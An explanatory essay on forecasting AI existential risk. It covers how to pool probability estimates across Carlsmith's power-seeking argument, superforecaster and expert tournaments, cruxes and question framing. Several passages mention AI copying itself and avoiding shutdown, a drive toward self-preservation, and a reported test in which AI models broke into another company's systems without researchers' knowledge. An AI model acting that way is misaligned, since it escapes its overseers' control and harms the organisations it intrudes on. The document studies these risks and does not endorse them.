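Wallace would be alarmed long before the engineer, whose estimate stays below 7% until the damage happens and then jumps tenfold. Neither would have changed any of their original answers. Both start at 2%, but Wallace thinks people probably won't reach the dangerous situation by 2070 and will be in serious trouble if they do, while the engineer thinks they will almost certainly reach it and will probably cope.

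Wallace's estimate would be 17% if he learned only that the systems are possible. If they arrived while their goals were still obscure, he would also lose his reason for thinking alignment might be manageable. His estimate would be 46% if he then used the engineer's 80% for alignment difficulty.

Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel also gave similar totals, 0.5% and 0.4%, but their premises are much closer together. If they learned that such systems are possible, their totals would rise to 2.1% and 1.4%, so treating their views as interchangeable would lead to only a small error.

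Wallace and the engineer should also favour different precautions. Suppose a precaution halves the risk from such systems, and people could still introduce it once the systems become possible. Paying for it today lowers each person's total risk estimate by about one percentage point. If people wait until they need it, Wallace sees a one in ten chance that they will have to pay for it, while the engineer sees a nine in ten chance. Waiting therefore looks much better to Wallace than to the engineer, provided there would be enough warning.

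The engineer has more reason than Wallace to protect whatever makes warning shots work, such as honest reporting of accidents. If companies began hiding their failures and the engineer's 10% for high-impact failures rose to 50%, the engineer's total would rise from 2.3% to 11%. Wallace already gives that premise 95%, so raising it to 100% would only increase his total from 1.7% to 1.8%. Faster progress would affect Wallace's total more. If he came to share the engineer's 90% for timelines, his total would rise to 15%, while even certainty about timelines would raise the engineer's total only to 2.5%.

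### Agreeing for opposite reasons

A related problem arises in economics, where the Pareto principle holds that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, whoever judges on society's behalf should prefer it too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that people may share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it, which he calls *spurious unanimity*.

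In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group considers the traditional way of life backward and expects the bridge to end it by bringing in a flood of foreign goods and people. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. An international organisation has offered to build the bridge if the people agree. Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to go ahead, because the two groups' reasons conflict and the agreement doesn't show which to accept. He makes the same argument about a version in which both groups know exactly what the bridge will do but want it for opposite reasons.

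*Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, mentions a shorter example in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident of winning. Suppose each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a disputed island, which they could instead split evenly. Each expects war to be worth 0.8 of the island and a split to be worth 0.5, so both prefer war. But their estimates add up to 160%, so at least one side is badly mistaken.

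Mongin's argument is about preferences, but *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) extends it to probabilities. It points out that people can agree on the probability of an event while disagreeing about the more basic events it depends on. Wallace and the engineer do this. Taking the lower of their two figures for every premise gives a total of 0.08%, and taking the higher gives 49%. Their agreement on 2% shouldn't reassure someone who doesn't know which of them to trust on each premise.

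Agreement between people with different reasons can be good evidence when those reasons are compatible. If two surveyors measure a hill with different instruments and get the same height, each result supports the other. But Wallace and the engineer each reach 2% only by using figures the other rejects. This doesn't make 2% wrong. Mongin says that an observer might end up sharing a spuriously unanimous preference, but only after deciding whose reasons are better, which the agreement can't show.

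### Averaging the totals or averaging the premises

A committee that wanted one probability from Wallace and the engineer would have to combine their answers, which is called *pooling*. If it averaged their totals, it would get 2%. But it could also average their answers to each premise and then multiply, again counting Wallace's missing answer as certain:

50% × 65% × 55% × 52.5% × 82.5% × 85% = 6.6%

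This is about three times either person's total. Averaging the totals is like tossing one coin to decide who is right about all six premises, while averaging the premises uses a separate coin for each. The six coins can land in 64 ways, giving totals that range from 0.08% to 49% and average 6.6%.

In Bates's survey, people who gave high figures for some steps tended to give high figures for others, so mixing their answers lowered the average. Mixing Wallace's and the engineer's answers raises the average, because each gave high figures where the other gave low ones.

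The total also depends on how the committee handles the missing answer. If it used the engineer's 70% for the last premise instead of averaging it with 100%, the total would be 5.4%. There is no standard way to handle this. Pettigrew (2022) notes that there are far fewer proposals for pooling probabilities when people assessed different sets of claims than when they assessed the same ones, and that the existing proposals have undesirable features.

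Courts face a yes-or-no version of the problem, called the *doctrinal paradox*. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages, which he does if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Must he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant therefore pays if the court votes on the premises, but not if it votes on the conclusion. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule gives a consistent result for every possible set of judgements if it treats the voters alike and decides every claim in the same way, using only the votes on that claim.

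Dietrich and List show that a group can pool its probabilities for each premise separately without letting one member dictate the result, which isn't possible for yes-or-no votes under similar conditions. But the group still has to choose between *premise-based* pooling, which combines opinions on the basic claims and works out the rest from them, and *conclusion-based* pooling, which combines only the members' final probabilities.

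Dietrich and List argue for using the premises partly because of how people reason. If someone's belief about a premise influences her other beliefs but isn't influenced by them, those other beliefs give the group no further information about that premise. A group that pools its members' judgments on the premises also reasons as a single person would, from premises to a conclusion, and can explain its answer. A committee that adopted 2% from Wallace and the engineer couldn't explain it this way, since the two would give conflicting explanations.

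The main weakness of premise-based pooling is that the result depends on how the argument is divided up. Dietrich and List acknowledge that there is no purely formal test for which claims are basic. Suppose the committee merged Carlsmith's first four premises into the single claim that such systems will do over a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Wallace's figure for this claim would be 2.3% and the engineer's 3.6%. Their figures for the last two premises combined would be 75% and 63%. Averaging each pair and multiplying the averages gives 2.0% instead of 6.6%, though nobody has changed their opinion.

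Averaging totals avoids this problem. It can also include knowledge that people can't assign to a premise, as Kokotajlo's stated total may have done. And it preserves the way each person's beliefs fit together, whereas pooling estimates premise by premise can produce a combination that nobody finds plausible.

It does, however, give people unequal influence over the later premises. The committee's 2% implies only 15% for high-impact failures, far closer to the engineer's 10% than to Wallace's 95%. The engineer gave a 36% chance to the first three premises all being true, against Wallace's 2.4%, so the engineer's estimates for the later premises get 15 times the weight of Wallace's. If the first three premises did come true, the engineer would have been the better forecaster so far. That is a reason to trust the engineer about accidents only if the same knowledge helps with both questions.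 I expect it to help somewhat, which favours a total between 2% and 6.6%.

### Linear and geometric pooling

The averages so far are examples of *linear pooling*. Each person's probability gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the group's probability for any event A is:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A)

*Geometric pooling* multiplies probabilities. It starts from a list of complete possibilities, exactly one of which will happen, and gives each possibility s:

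P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × P₂(s)^w₂

The number c rescales the results to add up to 100%. With equal weights and two possibilities, this is the geometric mean of odds that Bates used.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare linear and geometric pooling. Under both rules, if everyone holds exactly the same opinions, the group does too. Linear pooling also makes the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. With more than two possibilities, it is the only method that meets both conditions. Geometric pooling instead ensures that when everyone receives the same new information, the group gets the same answer whether its members update before or after they pool.

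Wallace and the engineer illustrate both properties. The table gives them equal weight and uses their products, 1.7% and 2.3%. When the committee also asks about timelines, there are three possibilities: nobody can build such systems by 2070, people can build them but no catastrophe of this kind occurs, or such a catastrophe occurs.

| Probability of catastrophe | Linear | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
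| Committee asks only about catastrophe | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Committee also asks about timelines | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| They pool, then learn that such systems are possible | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| They learn that such systems are possible, then pool | 9.8% | 6.8% |

With linear pooling, the result is 9.8% if the news arrives before the committee pools its opinions and 4.0% if it arrives afterwards, so someone could raise or lower the figure by choosing when to release the news. Geometric pooling prevents this, but someone could still change the figure by choosing which questions the committee answers. Adding a question about timelines raises the committee's total from 2.0% to 3.3%.

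Linear pooling also has to keep each person's weight the same for every event, or the group's probabilities may not add up. The committee therefore can't simply give Wallace more weight on some events and the engineer more on others. With geometric pooling, if one person gives a possibility 0%, the group's probability is also 0%, however likely everyone else thinks it is.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* interprets geometric pooling as averaging the experts' evidence. This makes sense if they have all seen the same evidence and interpreted it differently, but it can lose information if each has seen different evidence. Dietrich and List imagine several climate experts who all start from a much lower probability and reach 90%, each because of private evidence. Together they know more than any one of them, so the group's probability should be above 90%.

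By the same reasoning, when two people both say 2%, their combined evidence can support a lower or higher probability, depending on where they started. If both started at 10% and separate, independent evidence brought each down to 2%, their combined evidence supports about 0.4%. If both started at 0.5% and such evidence raised each to 2%, it supports about 8%. In *Support for geometric pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart do identify conditions under which geometric pooling gives the answer an ideal reasoner would reach from everyone's opinions, but they call those conditions restrictive.

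In a more extreme example from Mongin, everyone agrees and an observer should conclude the opposite. Two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, seeing only their own. Suppose 5% of the balls are white. Each person then says how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball will say 5%, since the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 5%, linear and geometric pooling also give 5%. But an observer who knows the setup can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even.

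The example depends on the two people not hearing each other's answers. If they did, each would realise what the other had drawn and change their answer to 100%. Nobody can infer someone's evidence about AI so exactly from their probability, but a group loses less private information if its members share their reasons before pooling their estimates.

### Two totals from one group of superforecasters

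Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy on short-term questions in past forecasting tournaments. A group of them reviewed Carlsmith's report, and in May 2023 their median probabilities for its six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, but the median of the overall probabilities they gave was 1%.

Nobody has to make a mistake for this to happen. Suppose three forecasters give these figures for an argument with two premises:

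| | One premise | The other premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Forecaster C | 4% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 1% |

Each forecaster multiplied correctly, but the medians of the premises multiply to 0.25%, while the median total is 1%. This is the same problem the judges had, because a median works like a majority vote. For each premise, two of the three forecasters gave 5% or less, but they weren't the same two each time.

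Some superforecasters may also have stated a total probability higher than the product of their premise probabilities, as Kokotajlo did. The medians can't show how much of the gap comes from this and how much from people being optimistic about different premises.

The superforecasters' median answers are inconsistent if read as one person's opinion. Multiplying the medians for the first five premises gives a 0.5% chance that AI disempowers humanity, but the median overall estimate is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that requires this disempowerment. The 1% is the better figure to quote as the superforecasters' conclusion, because the 0.2% comes from a combination of answers that perhaps none of them gave.

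## What did disagreeing groups find when they compared their reasons?

The superforecasters' 1% is far below the estimates of many people who work on AI safety. The superforecasters may not have heard the best arguments for the danger, or they may have heard them and not been convinced. Three projects in 2022 and 2023 tried to find out which by getting forecasters to explain their numbers to people who disagreed.

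### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their answers. The institute gave prizes for good reasoning.

Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts, it used *reciprocal scoring* for distant questions. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and scored better the closer they came.

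The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points. These are some of their median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts only) | 8 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
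| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |

"Extinction" included any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors, and a "catastrophe" was an event that killed more than 10% of humanity. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe caused by AI was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was about four times as high, a smaller ratio than for extinction. Many superforecasters argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since some people live on remote islands or in isolated tribes that an AI would have no reason to hunt down.

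Estimates differed much more within each group than the medians did between groups. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. Some superforecasters were therefore more worried than some of the experts.

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if they had been looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and doing so more freely on questions where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not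 the short term, and overestimated how worried others were about the long term.

The extreme long-term forecasts are weak evidence of this, because someone who expected dangerous AI to arrive around 2050 would also give ordinary answers for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how worried other people are is a mistake, but someone who makes it can still be right about AI.

The discussion may also have been too limited to persuade anyone. Participants mostly exchanged written comments, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another said only about a third of his group joined in. A superforecaster who did try to persuade people thought 59 questions were far too many and would have preferred to focus on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

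The experts weren't a typical sample of their fields either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a serious danger. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

People with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of every kind of extinction risk. The superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, so the lower estimates may not mean that careful forecasters are less worried.

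### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament included many short-term questions so that the Forecasting Research Institute could later check who had been right. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the groups. Both had underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened.

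| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of these outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understand AI better if the four results were independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so multiplying them counts much of the same evidence four times. They also concern only the pace of progress, and someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon win mathematics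 medals could still be wrong that it will then kill everyone.

Expecting fast change didn't always help the experts. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

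Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. So far, the results give little reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100.

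### Where superforecasters part from Carlsmith

Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, ran the review of Carlsmith's report. The superforecasters first wrote reviews alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and gave their final forecasts in May 2023. Comparing their median for each premise with Carlsmith's original figure shows where they disagreed with him.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
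|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises. They thought it twice as likely that people would be able to build these systems, want to deploy them and find safe ones much harder to make. Multiplying in the fourth premise's probability brings the two estimates close together. Carlsmith's figures imply a 14% chance that power-seeking AI does over a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and the superforecasters' imply 10%.

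Almost all of the disagreement is about what would follow the damage if it occurred. Carlsmith's figures give a 38% chance that it would end in existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' medians give 2%. Those medians may not match any one superforecaster's views, as their 1% total suggested, but a 19-fold difference in the last two steps is too large for that to explain.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The arguments in the reviews hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to estimates alone from forecasters whose track record is mostly on short-term questions. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider AI less dangerous than he does. He also regarded the sixth premise as largely an ethical question, where forecasting skill carries less authority.

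He accepted that these reasons didn't let him ignore the result. If higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less so. Suppose he started at 10% and was 80% sure that the superforecasters would give lower numbers than his. If that result would bring him down to 9%, the opposite result would have to take him up to 14%:

0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%

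Carlsmith thought he would probably have predicted their disagreement, though he hadn't written down a forecast. The more confidently he expected it, the less it should change his view.

He also suggested that superforecasters may be best at judging how much each consideration matters, which is harder to argue about than whether it is relevant. This weakens his first reason. If their skill doesn't show in their written arguments, he could find those arguments unconvincing and still have good grounds to trust their numbers.

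### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with far fewer people and much more discussion. It ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields whom Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists had recommended. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

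Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows what each group believed about AI.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
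| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| When AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. "Severe harm" covered extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being.

The concerned group's estimate fell by five percentage points, but many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they heard during the project. Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to count as either.

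The institute concluded that lack of effort and misunderstanding were unlikely to explain the disagreement, partly because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of its summary noticed an exception: the sceptics' description of the concerned group's position left out the first point that group had made, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Soares had made the same point against Carlsmith. The sceptics may therefore have understood each danger but missed why the concerned group thought the combined risk was high.

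### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's headline number or narrow the gap between two people. The institute wanted cruxes that would mostly have answers by 2030, so that both groups could learn something long before 2100. For each proposed question, participants gave three probabilities: catastrophe, a "yes" answer to the question, and catastrophe if the answer was yes. The probability of catastrophe if the answer is no follows from these:

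P(catastrophe if no) = [P(catastrophe) − P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes)] / P(no)

A question's *value of information* is how much a person should expect the answer to change their forecast. A simple way to measure it is to average the size of the change after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data files, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance that very damaging cyberattacks using AI would happen by 2030. She gave a 3% chance of doom whether they happened or not, so the question had no value of information for her.

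The *value of discrimination* is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. Suppose the question is whether independent testers will find, by 2030, that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. A concerned participant thinks this is 30% likely and a sceptic thinks it is 10% likely. With invented figures for their views on catastrophe, the result might look like this:

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
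|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points |
| If testers find it | 27% | 0.5% | 26.5 points |
| If they don't | 17% | 0.06% | 16.9 points |

The concerned participant can expect the answer to move her risk estimate by about four points. But the gap between the two participants widens if testers find the ability and narrows if they don't. If the true chance that testers find it is 20%, halfway between the participants' estimates of that chance, the average gap afterwards is 18.9 points, which is about one point, or 5%, smaller than before.

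Almost any question would have this problem, because a person can't expect new evidence to lower her credence on average. If she did, she should lower it now. If both people agreed on how likely the testers were to find the ability, and the concerned participant would stay more worried whatever they found, the average gap would stay the same. A crux closes a gap on average only if the two people disagree about what the answer will be, or if the answer could make the less worried person the more worried one. The institute made a similar point, that if one question could be expected to remove much of a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

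One of the best cruxes in the study asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI models had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair, or about 5%, which is similar to the invented crux above. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations more than to theory, while the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without such a result.

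Changes in the sceptics' forecasts barely affect the gap when it is measured in percentage points. In the example, the sceptic's probability becomes five times as high if testers find the ability, yet the gap grows by 6.6 points because the concerned participant's probability rises by more points. In odds, the gap shrinks from a factor of about 250 to about 74. Someone could therefore report from the same result that the two people moved apart or that they moved much closer together.

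Most questions were useful to only one group. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. AI's effect on the economy, which people often argue about, was a poor crux. Both groups would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that some participants relied on people they trusted as well as on their own reasoning.

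### Is the disagreement about timing?

The institute identified four disagreements that remained at the end:

- how long it will take for AI to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every human will remain difficult even for advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Only the first is directly about timing, but some of the numbers make timing look more important than the other three. Both groups thought powerful AI would almost certainly arrive this century, and their forecasts for severe harm within 1,000 years were close, at 40% and 30%. But they differed by 405 years on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. They might therefore agree on most of the argument for danger, with the sceptics expecting the harm centuries later.

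A survey after the 2022 tournament supports this to some extent. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the median AI expert gave 6% and 7%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates was therefore six for 2100 but just over two for 2200.

The same survey asked how likely extinction would be assuming AGI, without saying that AI had to be the cause. Superforecasters answered 1% and experts 6%, matching the medians the two groups had given in the tournament for extinction from all causes. People often cite the survey as showing that assuming AGI made superforecasters more than four times as worried about AI, because those who answered had earlier given AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The rise from 0.225% to 1% may be due more to the different question than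 to the assumption about AGI.

The agreement over 1,000 years is also weaker than it looks, because the two groups may be giving similar probabilities to quite different futures. If the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over the whole period, they would expect about a 2.3% chance of severe harm by 2100, roughly 19 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. They must therefore put most of the 30% much later, or on outcomes that don't qualify as existential catastrophes, such as great unhappiness. The concerned participants gave existential catastrophe alone a 20% chance by 2100, which is already half of their 40% for severe harm over 1,000 years.

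More recent forecasts suggest that views on whether and when AGI will arrive account for even less of the disagreement. The institute now puts new questions to a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month or so. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to handle eight-hour programming tasks reliably by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

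The superforecasters still gave lower probabilities for disaster than the experts did. The Greek news site Insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article, reports that the panel's median expert gave a 5% chance that AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.4%. The superforecasters' figure was similar in 2022, at 2.13%, but the experts' figure was then about four times that. The gap has narrowed mainly because the experts' median is lower, which may only reflect the different people on the new panel.

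In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about this smaller disaster, though they were less pessimistic about the larger one. Their reviews of Carlsmith's premises had shown much the same pattern.

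The experts think faster progress would make the disaster more likely. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2%. If it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then, the median is 10%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of the population. The adversarial collaboration had left a similar disagreement unresolved three years earlier.

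The panel answered these questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In late July, according to Insider.gr, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. The sceptics in the 2023 project had said that real demonstrations would affect them more than theory, but the panel made its forecasts before this disclosure, so they can't show whether the incident had that effect.

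### How far to trust a long argument

The other explanation is that the groups reason differently about events that have never happened. According to the institute, the concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments could predict the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of mammoths and other large animals when humans arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, based on an interview with Ezra Karger of the institute, adds that the sceptics saw the world as more resilient. The groups also disagreed about whether people could coordinate to regulate AI.

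The tournament provides some evidence that the disagreement extends beyond AI. People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to do so for biological and nuclear threats. The most and least worried participants also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. If they disagreed mainly about AI itself, their expectations for the next few years should have differed more.

But people may trust long arguments more or less depending on the position they are defending. One reader of the institute's summary pointed out that sceptics can appeal to the historical record, since no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Anyone who predicts a break with that record has to explain why it will happen, which takes an argument with several steps. Another reader asked whether the concerned group used the same kind of reasoning on other subjects. If they trusted it only for AI, they might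 be making an exception for an idea they were attached to.

A third commenter argued that the sceptics' reaction was strong evidence against the concerned group's argument, because most long arguments about the future are wrong and this one had failed to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. He also thought the concerned group had more to lose by changing its mind, because people who believe they are saving the world may find that belief hard to give up. But the superforecasters in the tournament underestimated how quickly AI would progress, which weakens his appeal to the sceptics' forecasting records.

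Experts may also disagree because some are unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about nine common claims. The experts tended to hold one of two sets of beliefs. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, thought people could just turn it off, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that people might not be able to control and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Average agreement that someone can always turn AI off was 1.3 out of 5 among safety researchers and 2.9 among academics.

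Field found that the least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety. Overall, 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term. It means that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power, the idea Thorstad attacked. Field concludes that better communication should start by explaining concepts like this.

The correlation doesn't show that learning the concepts would make people more worried, because worried people have more reason to look them up. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme where Field did the work. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied. The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on whether learning makes people more worried, since its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and their risk estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%.

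Field's results also show that you can't infer much about a person's probability estimate from their expressed concern. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Similarly, many of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

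Timing and trust in arguments are hard to separate because they affect the same part of the forecast. Superforecasters now expect AGI about as soon as experts do, and they expect serious accidents. The two groups disagree about whether capable AI and large accidents would lead to humanity losing control, which has no precedent. Someone who thinks the theory is sound can still give that step a high probability, while someone who distrusts long arguments will rely on how people have coped with earlier dangers. The adversarial collaboration couldn't test which approach produces better forecasts, but most of its questions will have answers in 2030. The institute wants to know whether people who trust theoretical arguments turn out to be more accurate, and whether they trust such arguments as much on subjects other than AI.

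## How much does the answer depend on the wording of the question?

Rewording a question can change estimates of extinction risk by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for a percentage, the median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

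The follow-up changed two things at once, because the institute also gave people ten examples of probabilities. They included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Either the examples or the new format could have lowered the answers. An experiment that separated them would need four groups, and the two surveys supply only two of the results:

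| Median for extinction by 2100 | Without the examples | With the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | unknown |
| "1 in X" | unknown | 1 in 15 million |

One reader of the institute's announcement suspected that the format mattered less than the examples. Another wanted the survey repeated with the rare events written as percentages, and with "1 in X" next to common events such as a die landing on 5. A third expected the format to matter even with very few examples, because people usually hear odds such as "one in a million" about lotteries and percentages about elections.

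The lower answer isn't necessarily more careful. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction from natural causes over 77 years. Even if humans are a hundred times as hard to wipe out, the chance is still about 1 in 1.3 million, well above the 1 in 15 million that people gave for all causes, including nuclear war and AI. Since the same sample gave both 5% and 1 in 15 million, many of these people probably had no settled number before either survey.

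It is less clear what the result means for experts. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among experts, who had mostly formed careful views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. A critic accepted this but replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If the "1 in X" survey lowered the AI experts' answers only a thousandfold, their 3% for extinction from AI would become 1 in 33,000. Neither had data on experts.

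A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its meaning. Two questions differ in meaning if, in some possible future, the correct answer to one is yes and to the other is no. No such future exists if the only difference is whether people give the probability of extinction as a percentage or as "1 in X", so a consistent person has to give the same probability both times. When two questions do differ in meaning, people can reasonably give different probabilities, but logic may still limit them. For example, the probability of extinction by 2050 can't be higher than the probability of extinction by 2100.

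### Asking researchers about extinction

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest, which collected answers in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu (2026), the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% in 2023. The latest mean was 18.3%.

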